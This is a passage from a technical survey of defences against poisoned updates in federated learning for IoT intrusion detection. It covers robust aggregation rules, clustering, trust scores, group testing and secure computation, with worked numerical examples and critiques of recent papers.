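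where s is the number of samples each participant holds. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as participants join. The first comes from the malicious participants and does not shrink. With 100 gateways, ten of them malicious, the two terms are equal. With 10,000 gateways, 1,000 of them malicious, the sampling term is ten times smaller and the malicious term is unchanged. Yin and colleagues proved that no rule can do better on a broad class of well-behaved problems, so a larger federation does not dilute an attacker who keeps the same share of it.

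Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) The server assumes that at most f of the n participants are malicious and gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

Krum returns the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. A later version, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates, so it discards fewer. The proof for Krum requires that 2f + 2 is less than n, where f is the number of malicious participants and n is the total, and that honest updates scatter randomly around the same true direction. Guarding against one malicious participant therefore takes at least five participants, so Krum offers no guarantee to a consortium of three. The median of three values does withstand one bad value.

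### The rules on a single parameter

Suppose seven participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, −8 and −8 for one parameter. The first five are honest, and their mean is 1.04. The mean of all seven is −10.8 / 7, or about −1.54, which has the wrong sign.

The median is 1.0, the fourth of the seven values in sorted order. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the two lowest and two highest values, which removes both −8s but also the honest 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 average about 0.97.

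For Krum, n is 7 and f is 2, so each score adds up the squared distances to the three nearest values.

| Value | Three nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 1.0 (sent twice) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = **0.02** |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| −8 (sent twice) | −8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0 + 79.21 + 81 = 160.21 |

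Krum picks 1.0. There are only two malicious participants, so each one's score must include its distances to at least two honest values.

Counting only the nearest values is essential. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding participants can defeat a simpler rule, which picks the value with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If one sends −50 and the other −7.47, the second value is the average of all seven. The value at the average always has the smallest total, so the simpler rule picks −7.47, while Krum still picks 1.0.

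The rules limit the harm but don't remove it. The trimmed mean was 0.97, while the honest average was 1.04. It would still have been 0.97 if the malicious participants had sent 0.7 instead of −8, because trimming depends only on the order of the values.

### An honest house with an unusual camera

Now let the fifth participant send 3.0 instead of 1.2. It is an honest household with a camera that nobody else owns.

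| | Fifth value 1.2 | Fifth value 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five honest values | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Plain mean of all seven | −1.54 | −1.29 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three rules give the same result as before, so the household's unusual data had no effect. Its Krum score is 11.61, the worst after the two attackers', and a participant check based on that score would flag it next. The rules cannot distinguish unusual honest data from an attack because both are values far from the rest.

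Aggregation rules that discard outliers can also discard what an honest participant has learned about a rare attack. Suppose only one participant in seven has suffered web floods, and a certain parameter helps to recognise them. That participant sends 3 for the parameter, and the other six send 0 because they have no web floods to learn from. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum's choice are all 0 in every round, so the shared detector never learns to recognise web floods, even though nobody has attacked the training.

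*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee that allows for uneven data, for a variant of Krum that counts the n − f nearest updates, including the update itself. The squared distance between the variant's output and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With seven participants, two of them malicious, κ is 10. If the fifth honest value is 1.2, the output must lie within 0.32 of the honest average. If that value is 3.0, the limit grows to about 2.5, which is too loose to be of much use.

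The remedy is to mix the updates before applying a rule. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, again counting the update itself. In the example, the five values nearest to each honest value are the five honest values, so all five become 1.4. Each −8 becomes −2.62. The median is now 1.4, the honest average, so the unusual camera counts in full. This works because 3.0 is closer to the other honest values than −8 is. If the malicious participants had sent −0.5, the server would have averaged each ordinary value with the other three ordinary values and one −0.5, leaving out the 3.0.

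ByzFL, a software library for testing such defences, includes mixing and several other preparatory steps, such as clipping and averaging random groups of updates (bucketing). In an example from *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) with ten honest and two malicious participants and very uneven data, a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing held up well against one attack but did worse against two others.

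### What the rules did on attack traffic

Two recent studies compared these rules on recorded network attacks. Alkazaz (2026), in *FedSecure*, simulated 100 participants, with the server picking ten per round. The simulation used CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset with traffic from 105 devices and 33 types of attack. The table gives F1 scores. FedSecure, Alkazaz's own method, first discards updates outside the main cluster, then gives more weight to those that agree with the rest.

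| Method | Moderately uneven data, no attack | Moderately uneven data, 30% flip labels | Very uneven data, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.831 | 0.412 | 0.743 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.823 | 0.752 | – |
| Krum | 0.794 | 0.718 | 0.642 |
| FedSecure | 0.891 | 0.865 | 0.842 |

Krum and the trimmed mean prevented most of the damage from label flipping. But when data was very uneven, Krum reduced performance by ten points even without an attack, as the unusual camera example would suggest.

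The test was difficult for Krum because its guarantee covers at most three malicious participants in a round of ten. When 30 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about a third of the rounds will include four or more malicious participants. Some figures also conflict. In a comparison of training speed, Krum reached an F1 score of 0.80 on very uneven data with 30% malicious participants, but it reached only 0.642 on such data with none. Alkazaz says in one place that the results are averages of five runs, and in another lists repeated runs as future work. The direction of the results is believable, but the exact size of the gaps may not be.

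In the other comparison, robust aggregation did worse than no defence. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) used a reduced version of N-BaIoT with 20 participants and very uneven data. The malicious participants labelled harmless traffic as attacks. Plain averaging reached 97.4% accuracy, the trimmed mean 45.9%, and the paper's own method 96.7%. About 47% of the samples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 47%. The trimmed mean had apparently produced something close to that, which would give users a very large number of false alarms.

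Soomro and colleagues suggest that plain averaging held up because the honest majority diluted the bad updates. A trimmed mean can discard much of what that majority contributes when the data are very uneven. But three other defences in the comparison also ended near 47%, so the settings may have suited none of them.

### Clustering the updates

Clustering methods group similar updates and treat the largest group as honest. The server averages the updates in that group and can record which participants were outside it. *FLAME* (2021) is the best known method of this kind. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and builds groups by linking the most similar updates first. Only a group with more than half of the participants can count as honest, and the server excludes every update outside it. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to weaken any poisoning that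 got through.

FedSecure's clustering method needs only two similar updates to form a group, so two malicious participants that send identical updates would form their own. This is harmless if the server keeps only the largest group, but it would let them through if the server excluded only updates that belong to no group. Alkazaz describes the step both ways, so anyone building on the method should first settle which rule applies.

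Another common choice is to split the participants into exactly two groups and keep the larger. *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) does this after compressing one layer of each participant's model and measuring how closely it resembles the same layer of the shared model. The tests used 20 participants and two public collections of attack traffic. With eight participants flipping labels and evenly spread data, the detector scored 0.96 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 and 0.57 without a defence. However, the server always discards the smaller group, so it excludes some honest participants even when nobody is malicious, probably those with the most unusual data.

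*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the forced split in later rounds by learning in the first few rounds how similar honest updates normally are. If the typical similarity in those rounds is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a later update with a similarity of 0.62 is 3.6 standard deviations below it, and the server excludes it. The server also excludes updates that are too similar to the others, which may help against attackers who send copies.

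They compared the method with FLAME and the three rules on CIC-Darknet2020, a public collection of network traffic. The 50 participants had moderately uneven data, and the server used half of them in each round. After five clean rounds, the malicious participants flipped the labels of one class of traffic. The table shows the percentage of that class that the finished detector classified correctly.

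| Malicious participants | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.3 | 14.6 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 79.9 | 76.0 | 60.2 | 74.8 | 88.4 |
| 15% | 53.2 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 44.6 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.8 |

With 20% of the participants malicious, all four older defences recognised almost none of the targeted class, although their overall F1 scores were still between 0.71 and 0.74. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they recognised between 53% and 60% of the targeted class even with 25% malicious participants, compared with 84% for GShield.

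Chance seems to have played a large part in the results, since making 5% of participants malicious did more damage than making 10% malicious on the first dataset. The design also favours GShield, the only one of the five methods that uses the clean rounds to learn what honest updates look like. If some devices were already infected when the federation started, GShield would learn the wrong baseline. An operator could train the first rounds on gateways in its own laboratory, but the laboratory would need the unusual devices that customers own.

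### Comparing updates with trusted data

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small, clean dataset of its own and trains on it in every round, just as a participant would. This gives it a trusted update to compare with the others, in four steps:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between each participant's update and its own. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
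2. It uses the similarity as a trust score and replaces negative scores with 0.
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the server's update for two parameters is (3, 4), which has length 5. One participant sends (4, 3) and gets a score of 0.96 for its similarity to the server's update. Another sends (30, 40), which points in the same direction as the server's update but is ten times as long, so the server shortens it to (3, 4) and gives it a score of 1. A malicious participant sends (−30, −40) and gets a score of 0. A fourth participant, who is honest but has data unlike the server's, sends (−4, 3) and also gets a score of 0. The average weighted by these scores is about (3.49, 3.51).

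The method does not need an honest majority, because the server provides the standard of comparison. In tests on six datasets, it produced models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large share of participants were malicious and adapted to the defence.

FLTrust has done less well in later tests. In Soomro and colleagues' comparison on N-BaIoT, it was among the defences that ended near 47% accuracy when participants flipped harmless labels. In a second setup, where half of the participants had only harmless traffic, the same attack succeeded completely. The researchers were testing a rival method, and the outcome depends heavily on which trusted data the server holds. Alkazaz's comparison left out FLTrust because no suitable trusted dataset was available.

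For home gateways, the data may be easier to get than Alkazaz suggests. An operator can buy common cameras and plugs, record their normal traffic in a laboratory and infect some of them with known malware. The weakness in the example remains, because the operator will never have every device, and a household with a device that the laboratory lacks may have little or no influence on the model.

### Following a participant across rounds

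A single update may look odd by chance, but repeated odd updates are harder to attribute to chance. FLDetector, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, predicts each participant's next update from its previous one and the change in the shared model since. If a participant sent 0.5 last time and the change in the model should add 0.2, the server expects 0.7. An honest participant might send 0.72, while one that makes up its updates might send −1 and miss the prediction by 1.7. The server averages these errors over several rounds and looks for a group of participants whose errors are clearly larger. To do this, it must be able to recognize each participant from one round to the next.

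Soomro and colleagues apply a similar idea to attack traffic. An auditor measures how far each update lies from the centre of its cluster, in units of the cluster's usual spread, and how much that distance has changed since the last round. It accepts updates that stay within its limits, reduces the weight of those slightly outside and rejects those far outside. The researchers excluded colluding and adaptive attackers from the study, so its results apply only to simple attacks. (They also drew some of the training curves for rival systems from published final accuracies instead of running those systems.)

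A sudden change in a participant's updates doesn't reliably show that it is malicious. A household that buys a new camera will suddenly send different updates, while a participant that has been malicious since its first round may send consistent ones. A participant with a good record whose updates change should therefore be investigated before it is penalized, and a household that loses trust should be able to regain it.

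*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* describes a trust score that does not allow this. In each round, the server multiplies a participant's score by

exp(−λ · ‖update − mean of all updates‖²)

where λ sets how fast trust decays. This factor is never above 1, so the score can only fall. The mean is also the very quantity that attackers can shift. Take the seven values with the unusual camera, whose mean is −1.29, and set λ to 0.01. If everyone sends the same values for ten rounds, the malicious participants' scores fall to 0.01 of their starting level, an ordinary household's to 0.59 and the household with the unusual camera's to 0.16. The attackers lose most, but the unusual household ends with about a quarter of its neighbours' influence.

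A less demanding check uses the training loss, a single number measuring a model's error on its training data. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) describes a server that tracks how each participant's loss changes from round to round. The server reduces the weight of participants whose loss jumps or stops changing while still high, and restores it after several normal rounds. In a 20-round test on handwritten digits with five participants, one of them malicious, the method reached an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging.

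The method relies on losses that the participants report themselves, so a malicious participant can send a harmful update with a smoothly falling loss and avoid detection. The experiment does not test this because its attacker reported erratic losses. False reports alone cannot explain the result for plain averaging, which does not use the loss, so the malicious participant must also have harmed the model in some way that Bhaskar and colleagues do not describe. The method may still be useful for finding faulty gateways, which report their losses honestly.

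### Letting other participants test the model

The server can also have participants test each other's models, as in RADAR, the 2024 system mentioned earlier. RADAR groups participants that judge models similarly, which suggests they have similar traffic, and gives more weight to those with a good reputation.

Testers can lie, so the server should combine their reports robustly, for example by taking the median. If three honest testers find that a model is 40%, 42% and 45% accurate and an accomplice reports 99%, the average is 56.5% but the median is 43.5%. The median is much easier to use here than for combining updates, because all the testers measure the same model. Their data still differ, and a model trained in an unusual household may do badly everywhere else.

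Backdoors are a bigger problem for peer testing. If a poisoned model accepts a camera's scanning traffic as normal, only a tester with examples of that traffic can detect the backdoor. Most households have none, so the model appears to work normally on their data. Peer testing should therefore work better in a consortium whose members have recorded many of the same attacks. Peer testing also lets participants see what each other's updates reveal about their data, so households would give up privacy for little protection against backdoors.

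A related approach, FedKD-IDS (Quyen and colleagues, 2025), replaces the averaging of weights with a vote, so the shared model learns from the predictions of the participants' models instead of their parameters. According to *Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection*, it reached 79% accuracy on N-BaIoT when half of the participants flipped labels, compared with about 20% for an earlier method, and filtered out more than 85% of the malicious participants.

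### Making the checks harder to evade

An attacker who knows which rule or check the server uses can craft updates that pass it, so all of these defences are weaker against such an attacker than against the simple attacks used in most tests.

One option is to combine checks that fail in different ways. On very uneven data with 30% malicious participants, Alkazaz found that FedSecure's clustering alone gave an F1 score of 0.683, its weighting by agreement alone gave 0.512, and the two together gave 0.752. But both methods judge an update by its similarity to the others, so an update that resembles the majority would pass both. A length limit, a comparison with trusted data and a record over many rounds make a better combination, because an update that passes one may still fail another.

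The server can also group gateways by device type, then judge the household with the unusual camera against others that own the same camera. FedMADE, a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues, groups devices by their traffic patterns and weights each group's model by how much it helps overall. It improved accuracy on rare attacks by up to 71%. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025) also uses several clusters to preserve differences among honest participants, but tests this only on images.

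As with a separate model for each device type, though, an infection then makes up a larger share of a smaller group. Krum's guarantee covers at most three malicious gateways in a group of ten with the same camera. If only one household owns a device, the server has no other household to compare it with, so no rule for combining updates can determine whether to trust it.

The last defense is to filter out bad data before training. This is the most direct answer to an infected device behind an honest gateway, because the gateway, unlike the server, can see the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues suggested it but did not test it. DÏoT already leaves out traffic that triggers an alarm, but the gateway could use a much stricter threshold for training, since wrongly discarding harmless traffic only loses some data and disturbs no one.

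The gateway could discard any window with more than 25 anomalous packets, far fewer than the 126 needed for an alarm. If each harmless packet again has an independent 5% chance of looking anomalous, the gateway would lose fewer than one harmless window in a thousand, though it would lose more if anomalous-looking packets came in bursts. The 20% dose that got past clustering in the 2020 backdoor experiment puts about 42 malicious packets in each window. If the detector recognised most of them, the gateway would discard the window.

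The gateway should filter training traffic with an older detector, trained before the suspicious traffic began, because the newest one may already have the backdoor. The older detector will also keep out harmless new behaviour, such as the traffic after a software update, and the newly trained detector will then keep raising alarms about it. Someone at the operator therefore has to review what the filter holds back and decide when to let it in.

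## Finding malicious participants when updates are hidden

A participant check compares updates with one another or with a reference, but secure aggregation hides those updates from the server. In the earlier example, gateways A, B and C had the values 4, 7 and 1, and the server received three masked numbers that added up to 12. If C had sent −40 instead of 1, the total would have been −29. The server could have told that someone had sent a bad value, but not who, because each masked number looks random regardless of the value it hides. If C had sent −1, the total would have been 10, which would not have stood out.

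Poor data make detection even harder because, according to NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a malicious participant often looks no different from an honest one with bad data. The organisers of the UK-US prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning largely avoided this issue by giving entrants clean data, spread evenly among the participants, and not requiring designs to withstand poisoning.

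Proposed methods for checking hidden updates differ in what the server can still see, from the summed updates of small groups to little more than a noisy count.

### Testing overlapping groups

Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 that laboratories could save effort by pooling blood samples, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning. The server sorts the participants into overlapping groups, and each group adds up its models with secure aggregation. The server tests each group's combined model, then works out which participants, if malicious, would best explain the results.

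In the paper's example, participants 1, 2 and 4 form one group and participants 2, 3 and 5 the other. The table shows the results if the tests make no mistakes.

| Malicious | Group 1, 2, 4 | Group 2, 3, 5 | Still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | passes | passes | nobody |
| 1 | fails | passes | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | passes | fails | 3 and 5 |
| 2 | fails | fails | everybody |

If participant 1 is malicious, the second group passes, which clears participants 2, 3 and 5, but the results can't distinguish 1 from 4. If both groups fail, the simplest explanation is that participant 2 is malicious, but 1 and 3 together would produce the same results.

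Real tests make mistakes, so FedGT calculates the probability that each participant is malicious. It assumes each test is wrong 5% of the time. If each participant has a 20% chance of being malicious before the tests, and the first group fails while the second passes, the chance rises to 49% for participants 1 and 4, and falls to 5% for participant 2 and 2.5% for participants 3 and 5.

To test the groups, the server needs a small set of labelled data (100 samples in the experiments). It scores each group's model on these samples, clusters the models by score and weights, and treats the best-scoring cluster as clean. As with peer testing, this can reveal a backdoor only if the server's data include the attack the backdoor is meant to hide.

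In the main experiments, the researchers put 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four. Testing each group once has 256 possible outcomes, but there are 3,003 ways to choose five malicious participants out of 15, so the server cannot always name the right five. The method also fails when every group contains a malicious participant, because the server then has no clean group for comparison. The researchers chose the groups so that the chance of this is at most 20% when five participants are malicious.

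FedGT has two versions. The cautious version estimates how many participants are malicious and flags only that many. The strict version misses fewer attackers but raises more false alarms. In one test, five of the 15 participants labelled pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the finished model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. The cautious version reduced this to 18.3% and the strict version to 5.3%.

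The researchers compared FedGT with two robust rules, the geometric median and Multi-Krum. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and a server can approximate it through repeated secure sums without learning who the outliers are. It left the error at 25.2%. Multi-Krum did very poorly on the horses. On handwritten digits it beat both versions of FedGT when three or more participants were malicious, but the researchers had given it the true number of malicious participants. When five participants shifted every label rather than just one label, the geometric median did better than FedGT on the same pictures.

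On a collection of skin lesion images with very uneven data, both versions of FedGT resisted the attack better than an ideal defence that removed exactly the malicious participants. They did better because they also removed honest participants whose unusual data pulled the model in the wrong direction. This helps a skin classifier judged on one test set, but in a federation for attack detection, the participant removed could be the only one that has seen web floods.

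FedGT ran its tests only once during training. A follow-up, *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025), measured how well FedGT identifies malicious participants and whether more rounds of testing help. The table gives the F1 score for identifying malicious participants among 15, using everyday photographs split unevenly between them. The last column shows a different scoring method, which raises or lowers each participant's score depending on how their group compares with other groups in the same round and in neighbouring rounds.

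| Malicious participants | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, all rounds combined | Comparing groups within and across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

FedGT scored at least 0.96 when the data was evenly spread and it combined all the rounds. An operator who relied on a single round with uneven data would wrongly accuse many participants. The scores also varied widely between the ten runs, so one such result is not enough evidence to act against a consortium member.

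### What the group sums reveal

Smaller groups make malicious participants easier to find but protect individual updates less. The server can also add and subtract group sums, which may isolate the combined update of an even smaller set of participants. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation over r participants, where r is the size of the smallest set the server can isolate this way.

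In the five-participant example, each sum covers three participants. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels participant 2's update and leaves a mixture of the other four. No combination of the sums covers fewer than three participants, so r is 3. Poorly chosen groups can make r much smaller. If the groups were {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, subtraction would reveal participant 5's update, and r would be 1. The eight groups of four in the experiments have an r of 4, and a larger design with 30 participants in 12 groups of six has an r of 6.

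The proof covers only the sums that the server tests, but after the test the server also adds up the models of the participants it keeps. Suppose it removes participant 1 and keeps participant 4, although the evidence against them is equal. It then receives the sum for participants 2, 3, 4 and 5, and can subtract the second group's sum to get participant 4's individual update. Removing both participants would avoid this. A server should therefore count the set it keeps as one more group and check r again before asking for the final sum.

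Xhemrishi and colleagues point out in the follow-up that repeated testing creates another leak. Late in training, a participant's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine sums from different rounds to estimate what each participant sent. Suppose four gateways have the values 4, 7, 1 and 2, and the server tests a different group of three in each of four rounds. The sums are 12, 13, 7 and 10. Each gateway is counted in three of them, so the total for all four gateways is 42 / 3 = 14, and the gateway missing from the first group must have sent 14 − 12 = 2. The researchers leave designing groups that prevent this to future work.

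A group of four also gives modest protection, because a dishonest server can attack a small sum much as it would a single update. FedGT assumes that the server is curious but follows the rules.

The method suits a consortium better than a network of home gateways. It was designed for fewer than 50 participants, and the time its most accurate decoding method takes grows exponentially with the number of tests.

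### Rejecting a whole group

A server can avoid accusing anyone by discarding every group that fails. Zhao, Wan and Guan, in *ClusterGuard*, divide participants into random clusters that do not overlap, and the server receives one secure sum per cluster. The participants generate the random assignment jointly, with cryptographic proofs that let everyone verify it, so neither the server nor an attacker can choose who shares a cluster. As in FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own. It rejects clusters whose sum points in a different direction from its own update or contains an unusually large value. (The printed algorithm for the direction test keeps the clusters that score below the threshold, the opposite of what the text describes. Anyone implementing it should follow the text.)

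Zhao and colleagues report that the model stayed about as accurate as the original with 20% of participants malicious. However, honest participants lose out if they share a cluster with an attacker. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious, only about 10% of clusters will be entirely honest with ten members each, compared with about 40% with four members each. The analysis also assumes fewer malicious participants than clusters, which rules out clusters of ten here because there would be only ten of them.

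Assigning participants to new random clusters every round would gradually expose the attackers. With clusters of four and a perfect test, a malicious participant's cluster fails every time, while an honest participant's fails about half the time. After ten rounds, fewer than one in 1,000 honest participants would have been in a failing cluster every time. But the server would then combine sums from many different groupings, which is the privacy leak described above.

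### Proving that a hidden update is acceptable

When the server can read updates, it can shorten any that exceed a length limit. When updates are hidden, each participant has to apply the limit itself and prove that it did. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation.

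Each participant first sends a commitment to every value in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it fixes the value without showing it. For a value x and a random number r, one common form is

C = gˣ · hʳ

where g and h are public. Multiplying the commitments to 4 and 7 gives a commitment to 11, so sealed values can be added while they stay sealed. The participant then proves that each committed value lies in a permitted range, or that the whole update is no longer than the limit. The server learns only whether each participant passed, along with the usual total.

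Lycklama and colleagues tested a limit on the length of updates, with one malicious participant among the 30 or 40 sending updates in each round. Without a limit, that participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by making its update 30 or 100 times as large. With a limit, none of the three attacks they adapted to evade it planted a backdoor in a single round. When the malicious participant took part in every round and there was no limit, it kept the backdoor working at over 95% accuracy on handwritten digits. A tight limit prevented this with hardly any loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

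Those backdoors targeted common inputs, for example by making the model read a 7 as a 1. Limits were much less effective when the attacker chose rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style. Honest participants have many ordinary 7s, so their updates counteract the false label. Few have European 7s, so little counteracts the attacker's updates. A model meant to learn from rare examples will also learn the false ones.

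A backdoor for one camera's scanning traffic targets a rare input. Limiting the size of updates therefore helps against a participant that tries to take over the model in one step, but not against infected cameras behind honest gateways, whose updates got past clipping in the 2020 backdoor experiment.

A failed proof identifies a participant, but a competent attacker knows the limit and stays below it, so most failures will come from faulty software or careless attackers.

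Other systems can check more than an update's size. EIFFeL lets the server choose the test that hidden updates must pass, and SLVR, a more recent design, uses participants' own data for the checks. NIST mentions EIFFeL as part of a wider effort to adapt existing poisoning defences to hidden updates, but says that much of this work has yet to reach practical software libraries. Zhao and colleagues list ACORN, which also relies on zero-knowledge proofs, as a robust design that needs only one server but sends a lot of extra data. A richer test, such as one requiring an update to point in roughly the same direction as the server's own, catches more malicious updates. But participants must know the test to prove that they pass it, which helps an attacker design an update that passes.

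### Computing a robust rule on secret shares

Participants can also carry out the comparison themselves, on secret shares of the updates that none of them can read alone. Suppose gateway A hides the value 4 as the start of a line and gives the next three points, 6, 8 and 10, to three holders, one each. Gateway B hides 7 the same way, with the points 8, 9 and 10. Each holder subtracts its point on A's line from its point on B's. The results, 2, 1 and 0, lie on a line that starts at 3, so the server can reconstruct the difference, 7 − 4 = 3, although no single holder knew either value.

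Krum needs only the distances between updates, so a server can run it without seeing the updates themselves. *FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025) calculates these distances with ordinary decimal numbers. Earlier schemes had to convert updates to whole numbers, which reduces accuracy or takes more computing time. Decimals introduce small rounding errors, and Shahul and Harshan found that malicious participants can distort the distances by tampering with the shares just enough to disguise it as rounding error. Their version of Krum therefore considers how often each participant's shares look corrupted. With 30 participants, ten of them malicious, it was more accurate than plain Krum. The data in that test were spread evenly, which is the easiest case for Krum.

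Shahul and Harshan meant their protocol to hide updates from a curious server, but as they describe it, the server can recover each one. The server reconstructs the complete difference between each pair of updates before it calculates the distance, and it also learns the total of the updates it accepts. In the earlier example, the total is 12, A − B is −3 and A − C is 3. Adding these gives three times A, so A is 12 / 3 = 4.

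*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) avoids this by having the participants calculate squared distances on the shares, so the server reconstructs only one number for each pair of updates. It also applies the mixing step from *Fixing by Mixing* to the hidden updates, which improved robustness considerably when data were uneven. The server then learns the distances between updates and between their mixtures, as well as the final result. Two earlier schemes, BREA and ByzSecAgg, also reveal the distances between updates.

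The distance between two updates reveals far less than their difference, but it still lets the server see which household is unlike all the others, and in a small federation that may be enough to guess why. Each update the server already knows helps it narrow down the others, because it also knows their distances from that update. Egger and Bitar therefore assume that no participant colludes with the server. If b participants are malicious and z other, curious participants pool what they know, the scheme needs more than 3b participants in total and more than 2(z + b). For example, 15 participants can withstand three malicious ones and four curious ones.

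With two servers, nobody needs to see the distances between updates. In Chandran, Önen and Schneider's *FLiPD*, each participant splits its update into two parts that look random and sends one to each server. The servers jointly count the bits in which each update differs from the others, and drop any update whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. They work on the split data, so neither server learns which updates the filter dropped, or how many. Both then add noise to the sum of the remaining updates for differential privacy.

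In any set of numbers, at most a fifth can be two or more standard deviations above the mean, because a larger group of high values raises both the mean and the standard deviation. So if a quarter of participants are malicious, the filter cannot remove them all as high outliers, however extreme their totals are. If nobody is malicious and the totals follow a bell curve, the filter still drops about one honest participant in 22, and nobody would know they were dropped by mistake.

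The servers must not collude. Lycklama and colleagues consider this hard to arrange in practice and designed RoFL for one server. Chandran and colleagues reply that independent organisations have legal and reputational reasons not to collude. This seems reasonable for a consortium, since two rival members could each run a server. A gateway operator would have to find an outside organisation to run one, because two servers in the same company offer customers little protection.

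### A median from yes-or-no questions

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds the median without a server by counting how many participants answer yes to a series of questions of the form "is your value at most p?" The table applies the method to the seven values used earlier to compare the robust rules, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, −8 and −8, starting from the range −10 to 10. The median is the fourth smallest value, so the search moves down when at least four participants answer yes, and up otherwise.

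| Question | Yeses | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0? | 2 | 0 to 10 |
| at most 5? | 7 | 0 to 5 |
| at most 2.5? | 7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| at most 1.25? | 7 | 0 to 1.25 |
| at most 0.625? | 2 | 0.625 to 1.25 |
| at most 0.9375? | 3 | 0.9375 to 1.25 |
| at most 1.09375? | 5 | 0.9375 to 1.09375 |

The midpoint of the last range is 1.016, close to the true median of 1.0. Small committees of participants add up secret shares of the answers, check that every answer is 0 or 1, and add noise before revealing the count. A malicious participant can therefore change a count by at most one, whatever value it wants to promote. Only the noisy counts and the resulting median become public.

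The security proof assumes that fewer than a quarter of the participants are malicious and that the attacker chose them before the protocol began. The noise lowers the median's tolerance for bad values, and the paper gives a formula for how much. For a detector with 2,000 parameters, 20 rounds of training and ten questions per parameter, the noise could shift a count by as much as 2,700 at a fairly weak level of privacy (ε of about 7.8). With 5,000 gateways, that would leave no guaranteed tolerance, since the median can withstand fewer than 2,500 bad values even without noise. With 100,000 gateways the loss is minor, although corrupted committee members can add some noise.

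Giskard limits what attackers can do but doesn't identify them. It also shares the median's main weakness, which is that it ignores what a single participant knows about a rare attack. Touat and colleagues still chose the median because Krum and the ordinary trimmed mean require sorting or many comparisons, which are slow on secret shares, while the median can be computed by counting.

### Checks inside trusted hardware

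The program in a secure enclave can read every update, so it can run any of the checks from the previous section before averaging the updates, and it can release a list of suspected participants. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) mentions robust aggregation rules designed for Intel's SGX enclaves.

Using an enclave is the only approach that puts no mathematical limits on the check. The enclave could keep a record of each gateway over many rounds, group gateways by device type and test each update on recorded attacks. The protection depends entirely on the enclave's program and hardware, and a dishonest operator could defeat the hardware with an attack like TEE.fail.

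The list of suspects can also show the operator that something in a home is unusual, because the enclave may flag a gateway whose update differs from those of other homes with the same camera. A dishonest operator could also run the same updates through the enclave repeatedly, leaving out one gateway each time, and subtract the results to isolate each gateway's contribution. The program must therefore process each round only once.

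### Noise that hides the poison

Differential privacy conflicts with participant checks for a different reason. Its noise hides how much any one participant's data changed the result, including small poisoned changes. How much this matters depends on who adds the noise.

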